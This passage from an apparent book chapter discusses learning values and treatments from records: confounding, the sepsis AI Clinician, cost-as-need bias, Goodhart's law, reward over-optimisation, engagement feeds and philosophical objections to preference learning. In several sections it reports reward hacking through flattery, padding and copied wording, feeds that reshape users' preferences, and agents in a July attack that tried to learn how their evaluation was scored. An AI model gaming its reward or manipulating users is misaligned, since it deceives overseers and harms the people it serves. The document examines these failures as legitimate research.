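Hospital records show how a patient fared after surgery, but not how the same patient would have fared without it. To judge the surgery, a system has to compare patients who had it with patients who didn't, and doctors usually have reasons for operating on some and not others.

Suppose a hospital treated 100 patients with some disease and left another 100 untreated, and most of those it treated were severe cases.

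| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Treatment lowered the death rate among both severe and mild cases, yet treated patients died twice as often overall as untreated patients. Treatment looked worse than it was because of confounding, since severity influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. A system rewarded for patient survival that ignored severity would learn to withhold a treatment that saves lives.

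If the record includes severity, the system can compare like with like. It works out the death rate at each level of severity, s, and weights it by the share of all patients at that level:

P(death if everyone is treated) = Σ P(s)·P(death | treated, s)

Half of the 200 patients are severe cases, so treating everyone would give a death rate of 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%. By the same calculation, treating nobody would give 35%.

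Measurement error can undo this correction. Suppose the hospital records the wrong severity for one patient in five. Among patients recorded as severe, 47% of the treated die, compared with 35% of the untreated. Among those recorded as mild, 28% of the treated die, compared with 13% of the untreated. Treatment now looks harmful in both groups, because half of the treated patients recorded as mild are actually severe.

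A general AI system could adjust for far more than one label, including everything in the doctors' notes. That should help, but only with differences that somebody wrote down. A doctor may treat a man because his wife says he isn't himself, and not record that. The system must also avoid adjusting for the effects of the treatment itself. If it compared only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment, it would hide the benefit of any drug that works by raising blood pressure.

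### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from recorded outcomes concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, but the best doses are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to find better doses.

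They trained the system on 80% of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one American hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour periods, and sorted the periods into 750 states by 48 variables such as pulse and blood test results. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The system estimated from the records how likely each action was to lead from one state to another, then calculated the action with the highest expected reward in each state.

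The team built 500 versions, chose the one that looked safest on patients held back from training, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated the value of its recommendations at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' decisions at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses had the lowest death rate.

That last finding is open to the same objection as the raw totals in the example above. A patient who is getting worse in ways the 750 states don't capture may well receive unusual doses and is also more likely to die.

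The estimated values have a less obvious weakness. Nobody had treated a patient according to the program, so the team used importance sampling, which reweights recorded patients to imitate what would have happened under a different policy. A patient's weight is the product, over all the periods of the stay, of

(probability that the program would take the recorded action) / (probability that the doctors would take it)

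Patients whose doctors did something the program would almost never do therefore hardly count. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed a warning sign in the published results, where a policy of giving no drugs to anybody scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

The 200 patients in the example show how this can happen. Under the doctors' decisions, 61 of them died, or 30.5%. To evaluate a policy of treating nobody, importance sampling uses only the untreated patients, of whom 20% died. If the states don't capture severity, treating nobody looks much better than what the doctors did, although it would have raised the death rate to 35%. Jeter and colleagues give a similar explanation for the AI Clinician. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against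 the doctors but barely counts against a program that would have chosen a different treatment.

The weights also leave few patients to learn from. Seventy-two hours contain 18 periods, so if doctors chose the recommended action half the time, independently in each period, only one patient in 262,144 would match the recommendations throughout. In practice, agreement probably lasts longest for stable patients who need little treatment, so the estimate depends heavily on them.

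Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They show one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version advised no treatment. This is weaker evidence against the original system because their patients were sicker, they used one-hour periods, and the original recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time.

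Their objection to four-hour periods does apply to the original. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within a single period. The summary may then show normal pressure and a dose of the drug, which could teach the program to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes another criticism from 2019. The usual treatments for the sickest patients have consistently poor results, since many of these patients die whatever treatment they receive. A treatment that doctors have rarely tried may have good results by luck, so a program can learn to recommend a dangerous treatment to the people most at risk. Noisy measurements cause the same error by making the best-looking option seem better than it is.

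Three members of the original team co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which warns that such systems can repeat bad practice when people misuse them. Later researchers improved the learning methods faster than the methods of evaluation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out that researchers also estimate the value of newer sepsis systems from old records, so reliable benchmarks are still hard to establish.

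Some recent studies address narrower questions. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to decide when patients already on one vasopressor should start a second. The learnt rule would have started the second drug earlier and in more patients than doctors did. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment agreed with the rule were less likely to die. Confounders are easier to list for one decision about one drug than for every dose over three days. But the comparison still assumes that the files record all the important reasons for doctors' decisions, and only a randomised trial could confirm that the rule saves lives.

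### Cost in place of need

Even without confounding, someone has to choose which outcome counts as success. Survival at 90 days is a reasonable choice for sepsis, though it doesn't measure how disabled the survivors are. Many organisations choose an outcome their databases already record.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. Those patients could get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program automatically enrolled anyone with a score in the top 3%, and referred anyone in the top 45% to their doctor for consideration. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

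The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the predictions would have found little wrong.

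Obermeyer and colleagues found the error because they also had the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia. The researchers calculated that giving equally sick patients equal priority would have raised the Black share of those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

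The explanation is that health systems spend about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The program learnt this pattern correctly. The error was to treat spending as a measure of need, and predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected it.

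The researchers trained three new programs on the same kind of data to see what a different target would do. The table describes the 3% of patients that each program ranked highest.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
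| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three programs performed reasonably well on every measure of illness and cost, which is why cost had seemed a sensible proxy. But changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

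The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts mild asthma the same as heart failure, and it misses undiagnosed conditions in patients who rarely see a doctor. The health systems also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from the programme. Testing that assumption requires estimating how patients would do with and without the extra help, which raises the problem of confounding again. Predicting need more accurately doesn't test it.

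### Goodhart's law

The care-management program only ranked patients by a flawed measure, but a system that acts to increase such a measure can also make it less informative. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

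*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal. All four can happen to the commuter from the first section if her planner uses her step count and resting pulse as proxies for her health.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, so the planner overrates days when the watch overcounted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone, and suggests this form of Goodhart is the easiest to correct.

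Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, more walking may be associated with better health among people who take between 2,000 and 15,000 steps a day. A planner that assumed the trend continued and set someone a target of 60,000 steps could damage their knees.

Causal Goodhart happens when a planner changes a proxy that doesn't cause the goal. Fit people tend to have a low resting pulse, but the planner could lower someone's pulse with a beta blocker, a heart drug that doesn't make anyone fitter.

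Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. If the commuter's insurer gives discounts for steps, she may strap the watch to her dog. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The harm from the mismatch depends largely on how extreme the errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure M equals the goal G plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing options with a higher M still tends to bring a higher G, but G rises by less than M does. If huge errors are more common than hugely good options, as happens with some heavy-tailed distributions, then among the options with the very highest M, a higher M can go with a lower G.

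Suppose the true values of a planner's options follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for 999 options in 1,000, but for the remaining one a fault adds anything from 0 to 1,000. If the planner considers 10 options and picks the one with the highest measured value, its choice is on average about 1.5 better than a typical option. With 100 options the advantage rises to 2.3. With 1,000 it falls to 1.2, because the planner usually picks a faulty option, and with 10,000 it is close to zero. A measure that works well in a trial with 100 options can therefore fail completely when a more powerful system searches through 10,000.

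*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a similar case for a language model. The model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 2%. The reward ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, so it looks informative in ordinary use, but it ranks the bad answer highest. Training the model hard on this reward makes the bad answer common.

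### Over-optimising a learned reward

Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these judgements, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To find out what happens when developers take the last step too far, researchers would need to know the true quality of every answer.

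In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. At first the true score rose along with the smaller model's score, but beyond a certain point the true score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

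They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, K, a standard measure of how far the system's answers have moved from what it would originally have said. One simple way to optimise is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. K is then conventionally given as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and about 8 for the best of 8,192. The true score initially rose in proportion to √K.

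More preference data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the average improvement in true quality is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, provide no information about any others. Even a perfect judge who picks the best of n answers whose quality is normally distributed can expect an improvement of only about σ·√(2·ln n).

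If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The formula also implies that developers should base how hard they optimise on how much data they have, because raising K above ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise the limit and risks a decline.

Real reward models can generalise from one answer to similar ones, so this limit may not apply to them. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. They then used the trained models to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest true score they could reach followed the predicted curve closely, and only slightly less closely when a third of the judgements differed from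 the true ranking. The largest uncertainty is whether the same curve holds for human judgements, whose errors may be less random than those of one program imitating another.

Over-optimisation isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also describes a study by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who showed that under different conditions the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation finds.

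In practice, AI systems often learn to raise their score on a measure without getting better at the task it was meant to track. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this happens across training methods and model sizes, and that evaluators with better reasoning aren't necessarily harder to fool. The typical signs are padding, flattery and invented reasoning. In *Optimizing the Score*, a change to a system's instructions raised the measured match between its stated reasons and the desired ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system had started to copy the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

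Gao and his colleagues expected their experimental results to hold only while models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. That condition is becoming harder to rely on. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents behind a July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

### Engagement and what users say they want

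Social media companies use recorded behaviour as a reward on a very large scale. Their programs rank posts mostly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies, which in effect treats users' revealed preferences as what they value.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for users with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed them more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, so they are unlikely to have picked the most striking comparison afterwards.

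A later study of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests a mechanism. The program amplified posts that conflicted with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. Democrats often replied to such posts to argue, and the program may have responded by showing them more of these posts. The study hasn't tested this causally, but it would be a clear example of a proxy that fails because it counts angry and grateful replies alike.

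Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants were asked to design a feed for an imaginary person. They rated it as more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement, and its sources were more reliable.

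The researchers chose people who showed such a gap, so we can't judge from the interviews how common it is. Only four of the 38 people who otherwise qualified showed no gap, but the group was small and recruited online. People choosing for somebody else may also follow their ideals more than their tastes. Someone may sincerely recommend investigative journalism to a stranger and still enjoy celebrity gossip more.

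These studies show that a feed based on what users say they want would differ from one based on what they click, and that a company which records only clicks will not notice the difference. They don't prove that what users say is right and what they click is wrong. Both measures can also shift, since a feed can gradually change what its users want.

### Measuring several outcomes

An obvious remedy is to rely on more than one outcome. The combined index in Obermeyer and colleagues' study is the best evidence for this, because it removed most of the measured bias without a new program or new inputs. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, similarly propose a reward for sepsis that combines the main causes of death with the indicators in treatment guidelines. This responds to Jeter and colleagues' complaint that a program rewarded only for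 survival learns nothing about keeping blood pressure safe from hour to hour.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a feed that ranks posts by the values they express. Users can fill in a survey about their values or set a slider for each value between −1 and 1. One reason the paper gives for the sliders is that what people value may differ from what they want to see in a feed.

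Somebody still has to choose the weights. In the table of care-management programs, switching the measure from cost to chronic conditions brought in more of the sickest patients but captured less of the spending, and the data can't determine how to weigh one against the other. A system that optimises hard will also tend to sacrifice whatever the index omits. Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied when a proxy can never mislead in this way. Aouad and colleagues report that the condition is very restrictive, since the proxy essentially has to rank every policy as the true reward does.

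### Randomising decisions

Random assignment is the most reliable way to prevent confounding. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, severe cases and any unrecorded differences between patients will be about equally common in both groups. For the disease in the example, a trial would find death rates of about 27.5% with treatment and 35% without. It would need around 600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

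A system trained on the record could give extra weight to the trials it contains, or use them to check methods that rely on the rest of the record. But trials cover only a small part of life. Researchers can't, for example, randomly assign some people to take a job abroad and others to stay near a sick father. A trial of 1,200 patients also gives better evidence about the average patient than about any particular one.

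Randomisation does not correct a wrong choice of outcome. Social media companies can randomly assign users to different feeds and find out precisely which feed causes more clicks, but if clicks are the wrong measure, the experiment makes the company better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Staying uncertain about the reward

Developers can also lower the reward when it is uncertain. They train several reward models on the same judgements and subtract a penalty when the models' scores differ. An unusual answer that one model mistakenly scores highly will then get a low reward, because the other models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that using several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

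The method only detects errors on which the models differ. Ten programs trained to predict the cost of care would make similar errors about Black patients, and the similarity of their predictions would look like confidence. A system's uncertainty has to include the possibility that the target itself may be wrong, but the data that define the target contain no evidence of this.

A cruder precaution is to limit K, so that the system never moves far from the behaviour it started with. For a medical system trained on the record, this would mean recommending only treatments that doctors have often given to similar patients. The limit would prevent the risky recommendations for the sickest patients, and it would make importance sampling more reliable because most patients' records would contribute to the estimate. But the system could no longer discover treatments much better than current practice,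 and finding such treatments is the main reason to optimise outcomes instead of copying doctors.

### Human correction

Most proposals also rely on people to catch whatever goes wrong. Some evidence suggests that experts don't simply obey the AI. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians made decisions about real sepsis cases with recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician. They often followed part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying the rest.

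In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors corrected only a small part of the program's error. They saw information from the files of patients it had referred to them, and could decide whom to enrol. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The researchers note that administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

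The researchers could compare the scores of almost 50,000 people with blood tests and diagnoses that the program had not been trained to predict. A doctor considering one patient at a time cannot make that comparison. People's ability to correct a program probably depends more on having such a second measure, and on someone having the time and authority to use it, than on asking a person to approve each decision.

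## From what people prefer to what matters

Suppose a system knew how every person ranks any two options, with slips, noise and instrument errors removed. The argument's last premise is that the system should then serve those rankings. Few people would accept this without exceptions. Russell would give no weight to sadism and envy, and most parents would want an exception for a twelve-year-old who prefers never to go to school again. Anyone who makes exceptions needs a standard that the rankings don't contain.

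### Three accounts of a person's good

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), they have usually sorted the answers into three groups. Someone's life might go well because she gets what she prefers, because her experiences are good, or because she has certain things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, that benefit her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

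The woman who turned down a job abroad to stay near her sick father says she would do it again, so on the preference account she chose well. Her diary and watch show two exhausting and mostly unhappy years, so on the experience account she may have chosen badly. On the objective account, she kept a close relationship but gave up an achievement, and somebody has to weigh one against the other. A fuller record of her life wouldn't show which account is right, because people who hold different accounts can agree on every fact about her.

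Each account also needs something that the record lacks. Parfit imagines that you meet a stranger on a train and hope she recovers from an illness. If she recovers and you never hear of it, you have got what you wanted, but your life seems no better. Defenders of the preference account therefore often count only the preferences a person would have about their own life with full information. Nobody has ever chosen with full information, so a system would have to predict such choices, and no one could check the predictions.

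Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is the usual objection to the experience account. The machine would give people any experiences they liked, but many say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than experience. However, when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay, which weakens this evidence. As for the objective account, a record can show whether someone has friends, but not why friendship belongs on the list and fame doesn't.

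The accounts mostly agree on everyday matters. A system that helps people sleep, find work and see their friends does well on all three. The accounts disagree about addiction, grief and sacrifice, where people most need good advice.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns that researchers often fail to distinguish between several possible targets, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences and interests. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from reasons and values. Suppose two patients refuse an operation, one because she fears the general anaesthetic and the other because his religion forbids blood transfusions. Both rank refusing above having the operation. If surgeons learn to do it under local anaesthetic,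 she will probably accept and he will still refuse, but a system given only their rankings couldn't predict this.

Sometimes people's reasons don't settle how they rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom. She may have no preference between them and still not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding £50 to one option would make her choose it, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or rate them equal, so a system that maximised it might steer her towards a country she had never decided she wanted to live in.

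### The is-ought objection

Even if we agreed on what is good for each person, a system still wouldn't know how to act, because what is good for one person can harm another. The system also needs to know what is right, and many philosophers deny that anyone can learn this from observation alone. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) apply this old objection to systems that learn values from human conduct.

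1. The record describes what people have done, felt and said.
2. No valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. So nobody can derive what a system ought to do from the record alone.
4. Developers can try to fill the gap with a further premise, for example that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in people.
5. That premise is unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery.
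6. Developers can remove the bad conduct before training, but then the system's ethics come from the standards they used to remove it, and they have to defend those standards.

Logicians have found contrived exceptions to the second step. For example, "few people are honest" entails "either few people are honest or everyone ought to wear a hat." No developer could use such a conclusion, and Kim and colleagues restrict the step to relevantly normative conclusions.

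The sixth step is the most useful in practice, because it exposes ethical choices that look like technical ones. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learnt from whoever talked to it on Twitter and soon repeated their racism. A robotic wheelchair that learnt from pedestrians kept politely to the right, but only because its designers had picked polite pedestrians. The Moral Machine website collected more than 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save, and researchers used them to infer how much people in each region value different kinds of victim. The scenarios left out race. Kim and colleagues point out that this was an ethical choice, and that it also made the results a less accurate description of what people value.

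*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes the same objection and adds that the premise in the fourth step is self-defeating, because even people don't want to have the values they observe in others. This argument counts against copying what people do, but less strongly against learning from everything they have expressed, since that includes their disapproval of one another.

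The objection still leaves a large role for observation. Kim and colleagues would derive principles, such as respect for autonomy, by reasoning, and use observation to find out whether a particular action satisfies them. For instance, a system can't respect a patient's plans without knowing what they are. The proposal is weakest on where the principles come from. They doubt that machines should learn from ethicists' intuitions, partly because ethicists disagree, but ethicists disagree about principles too.

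### Preferences shaped by deprivation

People often learn to want only what they can get. Amartya Sen gives an example in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, about 48% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen took this as a sign that the widows had learnt to expect little. A system that assigned doctors based on these reports would have sent nearly all the doctors to the men.

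Doctors could have examined the widows, since others can measure health, but there is no such examination for ambition. If a girl grows up where no woman has ever had a profession and says she doesn't want one, she may have a settled preference or may never have considered having one.

Letting a system discount every preference that people formed in hardship would be dangerous, because it could overrule the poor at any time. Asking people again after their circumstances improve seems fairer, but they will adapt to their new circumstances too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when preferences change through adaptation rather than learning, the later ones aren't better informed than the earlier ones. The case for educating the girl therefore rests mostly on the view that education is good for her, or that she is entitled to a real choice, and neither can be inferred from her preferences.

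### Wanting not to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) described addicts who want a drug and also want not to want it. The smoker has this kind of second-order desire about cigarettes. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that the utility functions economists use can't represent such conflicts because they treat each preference as a black box. He mentions a test in which children point at one of two trays of treats and get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray, even though they know the rule. A program given only the results would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

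The objection is strong against utility functions inferred from choices alone. A utility function over whole lives could rank a life without cravings highly, so in principle it could represent what the smoker wants for herself. It would still be hard to know how much authority her second-order desire should have.

A system that always served the second-order desire would help the smoker resist her craving. It would also help a gay man suppress his sexuality if his upbringing had taught him to wish he weren't attracted to men. Most people would side with the smoker against her craving, but would now say that the man's upbringing was the problem. In both cases someone has a desire and wishes to be rid of it, so people who reach opposite verdicts must be relying on a view about smoking and love as well as on the order of the desires.

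### Preferences that a system can change

A system that acts on people's preferences may also alter them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover this. It replaces the single reward function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how he judges events. The system's actions can change θ.

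In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose the system maximises Bob's approval at each moment:

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still dislikes such theories when he judges it. Each later one scores 100, so the total over ten steps is 800. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him, and by the end he will be glad it did. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks optimize roughly this objective.

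Relying on Bob's original preferences doesn't help. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learnt his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he ever has doubts. Serving someone's original preferences can also make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves the younger Derek's preferences would keep encouraging the older Derek to write.

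They compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the end | It can do anything that he will eventually approve of |
| The person's at the start | It locks in his early views, or makes Derek wretched |
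| The one he would have had at each moment without the system | It can't help him improve on that course, and may still push him off it |
| The person's at each moment, provided his preferences develop as they would have without the system | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | It offers clickbait, which pleases him now and disappoints him later |
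| That of one chosen version of him | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every version he could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | One dissenting version can block everything |

Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble the second row, according to Carroll and colleagues, which may help explain why they flatter.

Carroll and colleagues also observe that people's intuitions about such an example can change with the story even when the mathematics stays the same. Suppose the numbers describe a man who dreads physiotherapy but is glad of every session once he has begun. Most of us would then want the system to persuade him. No amount of data about θ and R_θ would let the system tell the good influence from the bad, because the data are the same in both cases.

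The eighth objective is the most cautious, and it suits systems whose mistakes would be hard to reverse. But it would also forbid most teaching, because some possible version of nearly every pupil would prefer not to have been taught. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

### The archive of a slave-holding society

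If a system were trained on everything people wrote in the American South up to 1851, its data would include ledgers and auction records of the prices buyers paid for human beings. The wishes of the enslaved would appear mostly in advertisements for runaways, because several states had made it a crime to teach enslaved people to write.

A more sophisticated system, which also learnt from the record which choices were mistakes, could do worse. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness, which he named drapetomania. A system that learnt what counts as irrational from the medical writing of the time might have classed their escapes, the clearest evidence of what they wanted, as a symptom. The same kind of inference seems reasonable when the smoker's sister calls her Monday purchase a lapse.

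Later readers will probably find something as bad in today's record. Many people have a guess about what it will be, such as the treatment of farm animals or prisoners, but their guesses differ.

### Praise, blame and law

The best reply to all this is that the record contains people's judgements about conduct as well as the conduct. Alongside the ledgers, it includes sermons against slavery, petitions, and from 1845 the autobiography of Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. Even Southern courts left evidence of doubt. A North Carolina jury convicted a man who had shot Lydia, an enslaved woman he had hired, as she ran from a punishment. In *State v. Mann* (1829), Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction because "the power of the master must be absolute", but admitted that he found the principle harsh.

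This reply does not refute the is-ought objection, since it is still only a fact that people have made these judgements. But it allows a much better bridging premise, that people's considered judgements are evidence of what is right. Nearly everyone relies on some version of this when thinking about ethics, and it doesn't imply that slavery was acceptable because it was common. However, the judgements can conflict. In *State v. Mann*, the jury blamed the man, the court excused him, and the judge had misgivings about his own ruling. A system that gave most weight to legal authority would have learnt the court's judgement, which was wrong.

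John Nay, who works on law and AI, nevertheless wants AI systems to learn mainly from law, though not by being punished for breaking it. They would learn what a society has agreed on from public law, and how to act on incomplete instructions from legal standards. For example, a financial adviser has a duty to put the client's interests first, and thousands of cases show what that means in situations that contracts didn't cover. People would still write the laws, and lawyers could rate the systems' interpretations.

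Law offers reasoning that a list of preferences can't. Sotala describes how American landowners once owned the air above their land without limit, until aeroplanes made this absurd. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed, since otherwise every flight across the country would have trespassed on many people's land. The old preference didn't cover aeroplanes, but the reasons behind it were still a guide, because landowners lost little of what they cared about and everyone gained a new way to travel. A system that had learnt to reason like this could extend old values to new cases.

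Nay argues that democratic law is the only legitimate source of a society's values, because its procedures for making and correcting rules are already widely accepted. That claim is too strong. Law mostly sets a minimum, and it allows people to be disloyal, cold and cruel in many ways that nobody would want in an assistant. It also differs between countries, and richer groups have more influence over it. The preference for democratic law is itself a normative premise. It is a good one, but elections don't guarantee just laws. North Carolina held elections in 1829, when slavery was legal there.

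### Learning moral judgements from stories

Other researchers train systems directly on moral judgements. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so each panel is already labelled as good or bad behaviour. After training on half of 1,387 sentences, their best model correctly classified 91% of the rest, compared with 82% for human volunteers.

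The comparison is biased in the model's favour. The model had prior exposure to the comic, and the volunteers were apparently asked to consider whether the behaviour was surprising, not whether it was wrong. Jumping a queue in a busy city, for example, can be wrong without being surprising.

The researchers' own values shaped the data. The comic began in the 1940s, but they used only strips from 1995 onwards because conventions had changed. They also tested the model on plots from a 1928 writers' manual, after removing racist and misogynistic ones and cutting the list from 1,462 to 900. They then dropped every plot on which more than one of five raters dissented, which left 555. These decisions were sensible for a small experiment, but the first two applied the ethics of 2019 to older material. The last removed the cases in which people disagree, so the experiment didn't test how such a model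 would handle them.

Language models have since become far better at this. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly above that of the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". This shows that a model can give moral advice that people today find convincing. A model trained on the Southern archive could presumably have given advice that readers in 1851 found equally convincing.

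### Learning from moral change

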